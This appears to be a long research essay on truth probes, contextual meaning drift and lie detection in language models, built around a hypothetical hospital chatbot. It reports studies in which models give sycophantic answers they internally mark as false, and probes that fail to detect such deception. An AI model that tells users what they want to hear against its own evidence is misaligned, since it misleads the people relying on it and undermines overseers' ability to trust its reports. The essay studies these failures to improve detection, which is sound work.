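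In *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, Grindrod (2026) argues that transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, combine parts of both views. Each word starts with an embedding, a vector that works like a standing meaning. In BERT, an early model from Google, the embeddings closest to that of "horse" include those of "dog", "cattle" and "bike". Attention then changes nearly every word's vector, and the design doesn't limit how. For example, it changes the vectors for "Birds fly" when that sentence follows "London is the capital of England", though the two are unrelated.

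Grindrod reaches a similar conclusion about polysemy, where one word has several related senses. "Book", for example, can mean a physical object or the story in it. On one theory, people store a core meaning and adapt it to the context. On another, a word's senses form a continuous region, so nobody could list them all. A transformer combines the two, because it starts from one embedding for the word and can move it to any number of nearby points. It treats unrelated meanings the same way, so the embedding for "rock" starts out close to those for both "boulder" and "punk".

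If Grindrod is right, the meaning of "safe" could shift gradually from *low-risk* towards *on the company's list* during a chat, with no clear point at which the sense changed. His account assumes that models interpret sentences, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye would deny.

Context changes a model's representations of words in fairly regular ways. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) compared the activations for about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt with those in prompts that mentioned, for example, the feelings each word evokes. Across 23 models, no single direction accounted for more than about 15% of the variation in how words moved. Words with many close neighbours moved less, and abstract words moved in more varied directions than concrete ones. How words moved in one model also helped to predict how other words moved in a different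 model. Hu and colleagues suggest that a concept's relations to other concepts can be stable even though context keeps moving it.

### A factuality probe that reversed

Lampinen and colleagues found changes that are harder to dismiss as ordinary context-dependence. They mainly studied the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, using the factuality probe they had fitted to balanced yes/no questions about basic science and the model's identity.

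The researchers' first probe was unreliable. When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two examples of wrong answers, the probe scored wrong answers to science questions as factual and right answers as non-factual. The model still had the facts, since it answered only 11.8% of the general questions correctly, while guessing would have got about half of them right. The probe may have learned to detect whichever answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the factual one. So the researchers fitted a new probe that also had to classify answers correctly on opposite day.

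They then tested the new probe after longer conversations and summarised its readings in a margin score:

margin = sum over questions of [φ(question, factual answer) − φ(question, non-factual answer)]

Here φ is the number w·h + b that the probe computes from the activations at the answer. It is positive if the probe classifies the answer as factual. Two invented questions show how the score works:

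| Question | Answer | φ before the conversation | φ after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do surgeons find chakras when they operate? | No (factual) | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| | Yes | −1.5 | 2.0 |
| Is it a mistake to treat pneumonia by balancing chakras? | Yes (factual) | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| | No | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Before the conversation, the margin is (2.0 + 1.5) + (1.0 + 0.5) = 5. Afterwards it is (−1.0 − 2.0) + (−0.5 − 0.5) = −4, so the probe scores the false answers as more factual than the true ones.

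The score compares both answers to a question after the same conversation, so it wouldn't change if the conversation lowered every reading equally. Using the same conversation for both also avoids a problem with many tests of lie detectors. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) points out that if the true answers all follow one prompt and the false answers another, a probe can succeed by detecting the prompt.

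Lampinen and colleagues replayed two conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. In one, a model discussed whether it was conscious. In the other, a model described the power of chakras, which some spiritual traditions regard as centres of energy in the body, and ended up calling itself a god. After each conversation, the margin for general questions remained clearly positive, while the margin for questions about the topic became negative. Gemma's answers changed in much the same way:

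| Questions about | Correct with no conversation | Correct after the consciousness conversation | Correct after the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | 0% |

People who build probes often hope to learn what a model believes when it says something else. In this experiment, the model's representations changed along with its answers, so the probe did not reveal a belief that stayed the same when the answers changed. Such a belief might still exist in a form the probe did not detect, but the experiment gives no evidence of one.

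The reversal also happened when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation, so it didn't depend on using another model's words. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the readings swung back and forth as Gemma took each side. Stories had much less effect than the conversations. After Gemma had apparently written a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, the readings for questions about the story barely changed. A story about a conscious language model changed them somewhat more.

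The changes were also partly reversible. The researchers added a turn to the chakra conversation in which the user asked the model to review its answers and the model criticised them. The readings then moved most of the way back, though the margin didn't become positive again. The effect was weaker in the smaller 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and the 4-billion-parameter one changed little, perhaps because it makes less use of long contexts.

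A conversation can also reverse the effect of steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change what it does. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction that made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" with no earlier conversation. After the chakra conversation, steering in the same direction made it more likely to answer "no" to questions about chakras. The consciousness conversation didn't cause this reversal, so steering that works in one long conversation may not work in another.

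Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only a few conversations and a narrow range of concepts. They took the probe's readings after Gemma had received an answer, so they couldn't easily check whether the representations caused its answers. The steering experiment used activations from before the answer and doesn't settle this either. Asking a question may itself have changed the representations, and the researchers don't know what mechanism produced the reversals.

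### Belief, concept or role

After the chakra conversation, Gemma may have come to believe that chakras are real. It may have started to use "chakra" or "energy" to mean something else, such as a feeling people have when they meditate. Or it may have been playing a character who believes in chakras. A change in how the model encodes truth can't be the whole explanation, because its answers would then have stayed the same. The probe also kept working for general facts.

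Lampinen and colleagues favour the role-play account, which Shanahan and two other researchers set out in 2023. On this account, a model's statements belong to a character it is playing, not to the model itself. This could also explain the activations, because keeping track of what a character would consider correct helps the model predict what the character will say next. A character who believes in chakras still thinks that sound can't travel through a vacuum, so the representations of general facts should stay the same. When the model changes sides in an argument, its representations of the disputed claims should change too. A story should have less effect, because someone who writes about a civilisation inside the sun doesn't have to answer questions as if it existed.

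The swings are harder to explain as changes of belief, because a person who changed her mind every time it was her turn to speak would hardly have a belief on the subject. But the role-play account is also open to doubt, because the recovery was only partial after the model criticised itself. If the model had simply stopped playing the believer, it might have recovered fully. The role-play account also doesn't require the model to have beliefs apart from its roles. The helpful assistant may be another character, and "what the model really believes" may then just be what the assistant believes.

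Researchers could use three further tests to separate the explanations:

| Test after the conversation | If the belief changed | If the concept changed | If the role changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about the same facts without using "chakra" or "energy" | The answers stay wrong | The answers become correct | The answers stay wrong while the role lasts |
| Set a task that depends on the facts, such as planning treatment for pneumonia | The plan relies on chakras | The plan relies on medicine | The plan relies on medicine if the role doesn't extend to it |
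| End the role without giving new evidence | The answers stay wrong | The old wording still gets wrong answers | The answers become correct |

None of these tests is decisive alone. A committed character would plan treatment in character, and a request to stop acting might remind a model of facts it had overlooked. The tests also assume that the model had a belief before anyone asked. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) makes this point about a guessing game in which researchers repeatedly asked a model which secret it had chosen. The researchers concluded from its drifting answers that its belief was changing, but the model may never have settled on a secret, and each question may have led it to choose one.

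In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) ran tests of this kind on models playing historical characters. A model playing Darwin, for example, might say that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether. They put probe scores on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. Prompts and examples barely changed how Llama 3.3 70B represented the truth, although it played the characters convincingly. Even fine-tuning (further training) on 300 in-character answers raised the scores of the characters' false beliefs by only 0.05.

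The fine-tuned model also gave up those beliefs easily. When the researchers made it assert one and then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree," it defended the claim 14.2% of the time, compared with 64.9% for true statements from the character's era. It often backed down without leaving the role.

Other kinds of training had larger effects. A more thorough method of training a character raised the scores by 0.124, and the model defended the character's false beliefs 62.3% of the time. Sturgeon and colleagues also tested emergent misalignment, where training a model on narrow examples of bad behaviour, such as harmful medical advice, makes it behave badly in many other situations. This raised the scores of false statements that denied or excused historical atrocities by 0.28. The model defended false claims 56% of the time and used them in later reasoning 82% of the time. This looks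 much more like a change of belief than a change of role.

These results make it harder to explain Gemma's reversal as role-play alone, because Llama played roles without a similar reversal. But the studies used different models, questions and ways of creating a role. Llama received a description of its character or a series of short biographical answers, while Gemma received a conversation in which a model committed itself further with each turn. Sturgeon and colleagues also read the activations from statements in the user's messages, whereas Lampinen and colleagues used the model's own answers. This probably doesn't explain the difference, because Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they put the statements in the model's messages. Running both sets of tests on one model after the same conversations would help to find the cause.

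A holist would doubt that a changed belief and a changed concept are different explanations. The chakra conversation may have led Gemma to accept that chakras store energy, that blocked ones cause illness and that doctors overlook them. If a concept's links to other concepts determine what it is, these new beliefs also change the concept of a chakra. A strict holist would add that rephrasing the question can't separate the two explanations, because "illness" and "doctor" now have different links as well. Quine might say that there is no fact about whether the belief or the concept changed.

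Under Jackman's moderate holism, the test still makes sense, because many different sets of beliefs can give a word the same meaning. Gemma still answered 95% of the general questions correctly, which suggests that most of its other words had kept their meanings. Researchers could use those words to find out what it now meant by "chakra".

### New meanings from context

A model can also learn a new use for a word from the conversation alone. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) placed unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" on a grid. Without showing Llama 3.1 8B the grid, they gave it a long list of words produced by moving at random between neighboring squares. The model had to predict a word next to the last one on the grid.

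To find out whether the model's representations came to match the grid, they used a measure called Dirichlet energy:

energy = sum over neighbouring words i and j of |x_i − x_j|²

Here x_i is the average activation for word i. The energy is low if neighboring words on the grid have similar activations. As the list grew longer, the energy fell to its minimum, and shortly afterwards the model's predictions improved rapidly. When the researchers plotted the average activations, the words formed a rough grid. In a version that used a ring instead of a grid, "apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer, as expected for two fruits, but were on opposite sides of the ring in a later layer.

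Park and colleagues connect this to the theory that a concept's meaning comes from its conceptual role. On that theory, "apple" acquired a new meaning because it acquired new links. But the model may only have used "apple" as a label for a place, as a company might call a meeting room "Apple" without changing anyone's concept of the fruit. The researchers' test with days of the week supports this interpretation. They arranged the days in a new order, and the model learned to follow it. The usual circle from Monday to Sunday still accounted for most of the variation in the activations, while the new order appeared in other directions.

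A flip could therefore add a new representation without erasing the old one. On the customer line, the model might link "safe" to the company's list in one set of directions and to low risk in another. Researchers would have to find out which set guided the model's advice.

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that open models had difficulty using new meanings they had learned from a prompt, even when their activations encoded those meanings. The best closed models couldn't reliably use new patterns from a prompt either. If a model can't reason with a new meaning, the fact that it encodes that meaning is only weak evidence that it has a new concept.

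### Movement along curved surfaces

A single probe direction suggests that beliefs move along a straight line between false and true. Some researchers instead describe beliefs as moving along curved surfaces, called manifolds, in activation space.

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of random numbers. The first 1,000 numbers were scattered around 300, and the rest were scattered just as widely around 700. After the switch, the model's predictions soon centred on 700, but for about 300 tokens they were more spread out than the numbers. The extra spread looked like temporary uncertainty about how the numbers had changed. The model's activations for different averages lay along a curve, and the researchers could trace how they moved from one average to the other.

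Steering works better when it follows the curve. To make the model predict numbers around 500, the researchers first moved its activations halfway along a straight line between those for 300 and those for 700. The predictions moved towards 500, but they also became much more spread out. Following the curve kept the spread closer to what it should have been. The curve also causes problems for probes. A probe that could tell apart two nearby averages didn't work well for averages further along the curve. It measures position along only one direction, so if the curve bends back, its reading can fall while the average keeps rising.

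It is unclear whether anything like this happened to Gemma. A bend could reverse a probe's reading without any change in the model's beliefs, but Gemma's answers reversed too. Sarfati and colleagues also use "belief" to mean an estimate of how some numbers vary, which is much simpler than an opinion about medicine.

Stories are closer to ordinary conversation. In *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026), researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B after each sentence of a short story to rate how happy, sad or frightening the story was. They also fitted probes to predict these ratings from activations recorded before each question. The predictions were usually off by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one story, the model's happiness ratings dropped when the hero fell into a hole and rose when he rescued the creatures trapped there. Because the same probes worked throughout the stories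 and the ratings followed the plot, the natural explanation is that the model changed its judgement of the story while its concept of happiness stayed the same.

Steering also revealed links between concepts. When Bigelow and colleagues steered the model towards sadness, its ratings for anger rose and those for happiness fell. The closer two emotions were in the space of the model's ratings, the more steering one tended to affect the other. A holist would expect this, but an atomist could explain it by saying that sad events in stories often make characters angry. The researchers chose only a few sets of concepts to study, and the model rated each story as a whole rather than the characters in it.

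### Tools that assume fixed meanings

Many tools for studying activations were not designed for this kind of movement. Sparse autoencoders, for example, process each token's activations separately. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) shows that this amounts to assuming that the features at one point in a text are independent of those before it, and that a model needs about the same number of features throughout. Neither assumption was true of the models studied. Activations became more complex as a text went on, and the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variation in a given token's activations.

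Their alternative splits each activation into a part that the earlier text predicts and a part that is new:

activation = predictable part + new part + error

The predictable part followed slow changes, such as the move from one event in a story to the next, while the new part reflected what the latest token added. On the customer line, the company's instructions might show up mainly in the predictable part, and a customer's question about kidneys in the new part. But researchers couldn't tell from this split whether a feature labelled "safety" still had the same content. Lampinen and colleagues warn that people who use autoencoders usually assume it does.

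Probes can also go wrong if researchers fit them at the start of a conversation and never recheck them. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) fitted probes to detect whether a model's first answer to a factual question was correct. In one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score rose both when the model repeated a wrong answer and when it switched to the correct one. The probe seemed to detect whether the model had settled on an answer, not whether the answer was correct. The result was weaker or absent in the other models Tran tested, so it may not generalize.

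Instructions can also rotate the direction that best separates true statements from false ones. *Representations in Motion* (2026) compares directions fitted under honest prompts with those fitted under 156 prompts that tell a model to lie, and finds that their similarity changes systematically from layer to layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that even asking a model to judge whether a statement is correct can change the direction.

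Researchers can check whether a probe still works later in a conversation by testing it on cases where they know what it should detect. Martorell and Bianchi tested their probes for states such as wellbeing and focus by instructing models to adopt opposite extremes of each state. The probes still distinguished the extremes after the first turn in all 32 combinations of model and state, although two of the four kinds of probe had become slightly less sensitive. These results suggest that the drift they observed was mostly a change in the models, not a fault in the probes.

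A hospital could similarly check its probe on general medical facts during a long chat on the customer line. But Lampinen and colleagues' probe would have passed this check after the chakra conversation, because it still separated true from false answers to general questions. To test the probe on the painkiller itself, the hospital would have to assume what the model now believed about the drug.

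## Whether a model marks truth the same way across subjects

The hospital could avoid that assumption if the model marked truth the same way in every subject. The hospital could then fit a probe to undisputed statements, such as "Paris is in France", and use it on "This drug is safe". From the reading, the hospital could learn whether the model took its own sentence to be true, whatever the model meant by "safe". Davidson's interpreter starts with this kind of knowledge.

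If the probe classified the sentence on the customer line as false, the hospital would have evidence that the model was saying something it didn't believe. The hospital could detect this insincerity without first translating the model's concepts. If the probe classified the sentence as true, the hospital would still have to interpret it, because the model might have come to believe that the drug was harmless, or it might be using "safe" to mean "on the company's list". Detecting insincerity this way depends on the model marking truth the same way for drugs as for cities, which is Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity condition.

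### Early truth directions

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained small neural networks, called probes, to classify statements as true or false from the activations of OPT, a model from Meta. The statements covered six subjects, including animals, cities and inventions, and each probe was tested on a subject left out of its training. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on the larger LLaMA 30B in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). Their probes on the last layer classified between 72% and 97% of statements correctly, depending on the subject.

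Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark used a simpler method the same year, defining the truth direction as the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. Directions fitted to number comparisons also worked for statements about Spanish translations. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checks whether wording alone could explain this. A classifier given only the words scored 0.49 on the translations, while the probes scored 0.97 in models with 13 and 70 billion parameters.

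The probes did much worse when Marks and Tegmark fitted them only to "larger than" statements about pairs of numbers and tested them on "smaller than" statements. They scored 0.07 in the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.55 in the larger model. A probe that detected only whether the first number was larger would get every "smaller than" statement wrong, so the 13-billion-parameter model's probe may have learned something close to that.

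Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed a way to find a truth direction without telling the probe which statements are true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, has three steps:

1. Pair each statement with its negation, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat".
2. Run both through the model and record the activations. Subtract each group's average and rescale, so that the probe can't simply detect the word "not".
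3. Train a probe to give the two statements probabilities that add up to about 1, with one high and the other low.

For each pair, training reduces

loss = (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

where p⁺ is the probability for the statement and p⁻ the probability for its negation. If the probe gives 0.6 and 0.4, the loss is 0 + 0.16. If it gives 0.99 and 0.01, the loss is only 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the probe towards extreme answers even if the model is unsure, so its outputs aren't the model's credences.

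Burns and colleagues' method often judged more than 80% of statements correctly, slightly more than the models did when asked directly. This raised the hope that it could reveal what a model believed even when the model said something else. But the method was only 62.1% accurate on GPT-J, the only model they tested with the same basic design as OpenAI's GPT series and Meta's LLaMA.

### Negation

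Levinstein and Herrmann found that both kinds of probe failed on simple negations. At LLaMA's last layer, the probes trained on other subjects classified 82.6% of scientific statements correctly. On the negations of those statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", they did worse than guessing, at 40.8%. Adding the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised their accuracy on the negations to only 52.6%.

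Contrast-consistent search did no better, with an accuracy between 50% and 57%. At the last layer, one probe gave statements without "not" an average probability of 0.968 and their negations an average of 0.035, although about half of each group were true. The probe had learned to detect negation, even though the method includes a step meant to prevent this.

Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that better training data wouldn't fully solve the problem. A probe fitted to settled facts may have learned to detect "true and commonly believed", and would then fail on a newly discovered side effect that few people had heard of. Contrast-consistent search avoids labels, but for any statement x and any property P,

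Pr(x is true and has P) + Pr(x is false or lacks P) = 1

So if P is the property of being commonly believed, a probe for "true and commonly believed" can meet the method's consistency requirement just as well as a probe for truth.

Even a probe that detected truth perfectly might not be reading the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by predicting the opposite of what her uncle says, because he is always wrong. Her forecasts depend entirely on his advice, but he doesn't believe them. Similarly, a probe can turn a model's activations into correct answers that the model doesn't use.

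Later research explains some of the failures on negation. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* reports that in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, a probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" worked almost perfectly on such statements from layer 4, but up to layer 10 it got nearly all the negated ones backwards. In the middle layers it worked for both. The early layers seem to mix truth with whether the sentence contains a negation, and later layers separate them. This can't fully explain the failures in LLaMA 30B, because Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed in its last few layers.

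In the same experiments, a probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a certain country scored 0.57 AUROC on similar statements about five cities, where 0.5 is chance. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the activations did contain information about which of these statements were true. This limit matters more for medical advice, because deciding whether a drug is safe for a particular patient also means combining several facts, and a probe that works for simple facts may not work for a conclusion that combines them. The models had at most 9 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

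### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

The most thorough test of whether truth directions carry over is by Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They mainly studied Llama 3.3 70B, using true and false statements of five kinds:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides";
- empirical, such as "Water boils at 100°C at sea level";
- logical, such as "99 < 100";
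- fictional, such as "Peter Pan can fly";
- ethical, where the model judges whether an action, such as telling a jury the correct information, is wrong.

They also collected two kinds of lie. For sycophantic lies, they asked the model multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics and recorded its answers. They then asked again, posing as a user who claimed expertise, such as a doctorate in mathematics, and favoured a particular option. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. They compared this with a case where the same user favoured the model's original answer and the model kept it.

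For expectation-inverted lies, Ying and colleagues told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user then expects false statements, so the researchers counted the true ones as lies.

Every probe scored above 0.95 on the kind of statement it was trained on. Probes trained on one of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the other four. For instance, a probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical facts. But these probes scored only about 0.55 on both kinds of lie, and a probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, well below chance. A single probe trained on every kind of statement did well on all of them.

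It is debatable whether a truth probe should detect expectation-inverted lies. A probe that tracked literal truth should score close to 0 on them, because the labels are reversed, while one that tracked what the user expected should score close to 1. A score near 0.55 means the probe did neither reliably. A model that is pretending to be dishonest may also not be asserting anything, in which case none of its statements, true or false, are lies.

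The failure on sycophantic lies is more worrying, but some of the model's new answers may have been sincere. An expert's opinion is evidence, and a model that was unsure might reasonably change its mind. If it did, a truth probe should treat the new answer like any other sincere statement. The model switched on only 8.5% of questions, and less often when it was confident, as we would expect if it was weighing the expert's opinion against its own. Ying and colleagues got similar results when they kept only cases where the model's original answer was correct, or where it had given that answer a probability above 0.5. A sincere change of mind is less likely in these cases, but a model that is 60% sure could still reasonably defer to an expert.

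### Comparing directions

Researchers often compare two probes by the cosine of the angle between their directions. A cosine near 0 seems to mean that the probes detect different things. Ying and colleagues argue that this can be misleading, because activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. They weight the comparison by how much the activations vary:

weighted cosine = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) × √(bᵀΣb))

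Here a and b are the two probes' directions, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together.

Suppose that each activation has just two numbers, which vary independently, and that the probes' directions are (1, 1) and (1, −1). The ordinary cosine is 0, because 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. But if the first number has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1, the weighted cosine is

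(100 × 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 × (−1)) / (√101 × √101) = 99/101 ≈ 0.98

The probes agree closely because they differ only in whether they add or subtract the activation's second number, which hardly changes. For an activation of (10, 1), the first probe gives 10 + 1 = 11 and the second gives 10 − 1 = 9. For (−10, 1), they give −9 and −11.

In Ying and colleagues' experiments, the weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Each activation had 8,192 numbers, but the activations varied mostly along fewer than 100 directions. The close fit is partly expected because the weighted cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements. If two probes score those statements almost identically and one works, the other will too.

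This weakens one argument that models represent truth separately for each task. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026), for example, reports that directions for different tasks are nearly at right angles and gives this as the reason probes fail to transfer. But Ying and colleagues found ordinary cosines near 0 even between probes that transferred almost perfectly. However, researchers can calculate the weighted cosine for a new subject only if they already have a probe fitted to labelled statements on that subject, so the hospital couldn't use it to find out in advance whether a general probe would work on the customer line.

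### Sycophancy inside the model

Post-training may partly explain why truth probes miss sycophantic lies. In Llama models that Ying and colleagues tested before post-training, probes for factual and other non-ethical truths scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies at both 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. After post-training, the probes scored 0.62 in the larger model and 0.59 in the smaller one. Ying and colleagues suggest that this greater separation between sycophantic lies and other kinds of falsehood may help explain why post-trained models are more sycophantic, but they didn't test whether it causes sycophancy. They found the same pattern in two Qwen models, but only with a different setting for the probes.

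In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) argues that sycophancy and lying have much in common. Each layer of a model has several attention heads, which move information between tokens in parallel. In twelve open models, Pandey found the heads that responded most differently to mistaken users and correct ones. Between 40% and 87% of these were also among the heads that best distinguished false statements from true ones. Switching off the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised its rate of agreement with mistaken users from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging facts stayed about the same. Pandey concludes that these models detect the user's error and agree anyway.

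Probes trained on Pandey's sycophancy prompts scored between 0.83 and 0.85 on factual statements in three models, but only 0.61 in a fourth. The two studies used different labels, which may explain why this seems to conflict with Ying and colleagues' results. Pandey labelled each prompt by whether the user was wrong, while Ying and colleagues labelled each answer by whether the model had switched. A general probe might detect that a model marks the pharmacist's claim as false, yet fail to detect that the model's reply, "You're right", was insincere.

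Other evidence suggests that models do distinguish sincere from sycophantic agreement. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reports that the directions for the two are hard to tell apart in early layers but diverge from about layer 10. The pharmacist might then be able to use a probe trained on both kinds to check whether the model agreed with her because she was right.

In some models, sycophancy about facts may also differ from sycophancy about opinions. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, had users push back after a model corrected a false claim or declined to take their side on a matter of opinion. A probe trained on giving in about facts scored 0.91 on giving in about opinions in Gemma 3 12B, but only 0.61 in Llama 3.1 8B. A steering vector made from one kind of sycophancy affected the other about as strongly as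 the kind it was made from in Gemma, but much less in Llama. A hospital that switched models therefore could not assume that the same probe design would still work.

### Directions that detect truth but don't steer

Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all their domains, removed its direction from the activations, and trained another on what was left. They repeated this until they had five directions at right angles to one another, all of which worked fairly well in every domain. After also removing directions that only some domains shared, they still found directions that worked in one domain and were close to chance in the others. They conclude that a model's truth directions range from general to narrow.

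They then tested whether these directions affected what Llama 3.1 8B was likely to say. For each of 1,024 factual questions, they paired the correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. They steered the model along a direction and measured the change in

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

Narrow directions raised this by 0.05 on average, which made the correct answer about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, which made the correct answer about 7% less likely relative to the wrong one. These effects were small and rarely changed which answer the model rated more likely.

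Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a combination of narrow ones, and that only the narrow ones affect the model's output. They also note that the test used only factual questions, while the general direction included information about sycophancy that may have interfered. If their first explanation is right, the general direction is like the forecasts based on the uncle's advice. Researchers can use it to tell true statements from false ones, but the model doesn't, so the direction wouldn't meet Herrmann and Levinstein's use condition. The hospital could still use it to detect lies, as long as it kept working.

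### One notion of truth or many

A probe trained to detect truth in one kind of statement may fail on another only because researchers haven't found a direction that works for both. Ying and colleagues' probes for factual truth failed on sycophantic lies even though such a direction existed. Their results are a good reason to doubt the conclusion, which several research groups have drawn from failed transfer, that models have many separate notions of truth.

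Finding a shared direction doesn't show that the model has a single notion of truth. A probe trained on every subject could add together several unrelated cues that each work in only one subject. Successful transfer can also be misleading. *Rift* (2026) describes a lie detector for a small Qwen model that transferred perfectly between geography, science and history, but it had only twelve facts from each subject and may have learned differences in how honest and dishonest answers were phrased.

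A model could also have one notion of truth while marking it along different directions for different subjects. A pharmacist checks a side effect in a reference book and a dose by redoing the calculation, but she means the same thing when she calls either one true. A model might likewise have several ways of working out whether something is true. A better test than comparing directions would be whether it can combine the results. Suppose it recommends a dose based on a fact about the kidneys and a calculation. If it withdraws the recommendation when researchers make it represent either one as false, it is treating both directions as marking truth.

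For the hospital, the more urgent problem is that Ying and colleagues' joint probe detected sycophantic lies only after training on examples of them. They warn that new kinds of deception may evade even a detector trained on many kinds. A probe for the customer line would therefore need examples of the model lying there about drugs, and the hospital could label those examples only if it already knew what the model believed.

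### Probes based on characters

Another way to make probes more general is to look for the kind of character a model is playing instead of the truth of what it says. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, had Llama 3.2 3B answer questions as eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact-checker. They averaged the activations for each character and found the three directions along which the characters differed most. They then trained probes using only each new activation's position along those three directions.

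They tested the probes on five sets of examples of deception and five of sycophancy. For most pairs of sets, a probe trained on one worked better on the other than an ordinary probe did, especially where ordinary probes had done badly. Some probes got worse at classifying examples from the set they were trained on. We might expect this if the three numbers left out details peculiar to one set. The sycophancy sets still fell into two groups, with probes transferring well within each group but less well between them. An 8-billion-parameter model gave broadly similar results.

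Mahadik and Skapars didn't test these probes on plain true and false statements, and the probes might not detect truth. If the manufacturer's instructions made the model talk like a salesman, a character-based probe might flag it even when it said something true that it believed. The probe might also miss a model that was sincere but had changed what it meant by "safe". The pharmacist could use the probe to judge when to be suspicious, but not to work out which of the model's sentences to doubt.

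### Knowing a fact and checking a sentence

A model may also use different processes to state a fact and to judge whether a statement of it is true. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answered yes or no when asked whether a banana is yellow. They found no clear evidence for the process they had expected, in which the model first works out the colour of a banana and then compares it with "yellow".

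When Kamath and colleagues had a model check a claim about the colour of bananas, some attention heads responded if the stated colour fitted bananas and others if it didn't. Adding "red" and suppressing "yellow" in the input to these heads changed the model's answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also helped the model check sums. Asked whether 18 + 5 = 23, the model seemed to detect that 18 and 23 are five apart, without first adding 18 and 5. This suggests that a model can use some of the same attention heads to check different kinds of claim, although the researchers studied only a few examples.

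Kamath and colleagues conclude that checking an answer and working one out involve distinct mechanisms, but not that the two are unconnected. The heads that do the checking use the model's information about the subject, such as bananas and colours. People also check answers without working them out. As Kamath and colleagues point out, anyone can see that 24 × 4 is not 1,023,331 without doing the multiplication. The Decoder's article *AI models don't have a unified "self"* makes a stronger claim than this evidence supports. It says Claude uses unconnected mechanisms to know that bananas are yellow and to confirm that "Bananas are yellow" is true. It quotes Josh Batson of Anthropic, who compares asking what a model really thinks to asking what a book thinks when one page praises pizza and another praises pasta.

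Still, the difference matters for how the hospital trains its probe. If the hospital trains it on activations recorded while the model reads true and false statements about drugs, the probe may learn how the model checks a sentence, while the pharmacist wants to know whether the model believes the advice it writes. Asking a model whether a statement is correct can change the truth direction, and *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* reports that in some layers this made probes trained on bare statements of simple facts work much worse. So the hospital would have to test its probe on advice the model wrote, including some that the hospital had good reason to think the model didn't believe.

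## Whether a model's statements match its actions and confidence

A model's actions can give the hospital good reason to think it doesn't believe its own advice. Suppose the model on the customer line tells people that the painkiller is safe for weak kidneys, but when it processes orders, it holds back every order from a customer on dialysis. It probably doesn't believe what it is telling people. If it sends those orders out, it may believe its advice, or it may be obeying the company in both tasks. Several groups of researchers have compared what models say with what they do, with the reasons they give and with how confident they seem.

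### Opinions and actions after long conversations

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues measured models' statements and actions before and after a long task. In the task, the model debated another model, faced ten rounds of persuasion, read up to 80,000 words of political writing or did research on the web. They measured stated beliefs by asking the model to choose between two positions, such as supporting or opposing a ban on single-use plastics. They measured behaviour by giving the model a job in which each available action implied a position. For example, choosing a vegan restaurant might imply support for veganism.

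| Model | Task | Changed its stated belief | Changed its behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Debate | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| GPT-5 | Persuasion with facts | 72.7% | 43.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Debate | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Persuasion with facts | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| Grok 4 | Reading | 27.2% | 23.3% |
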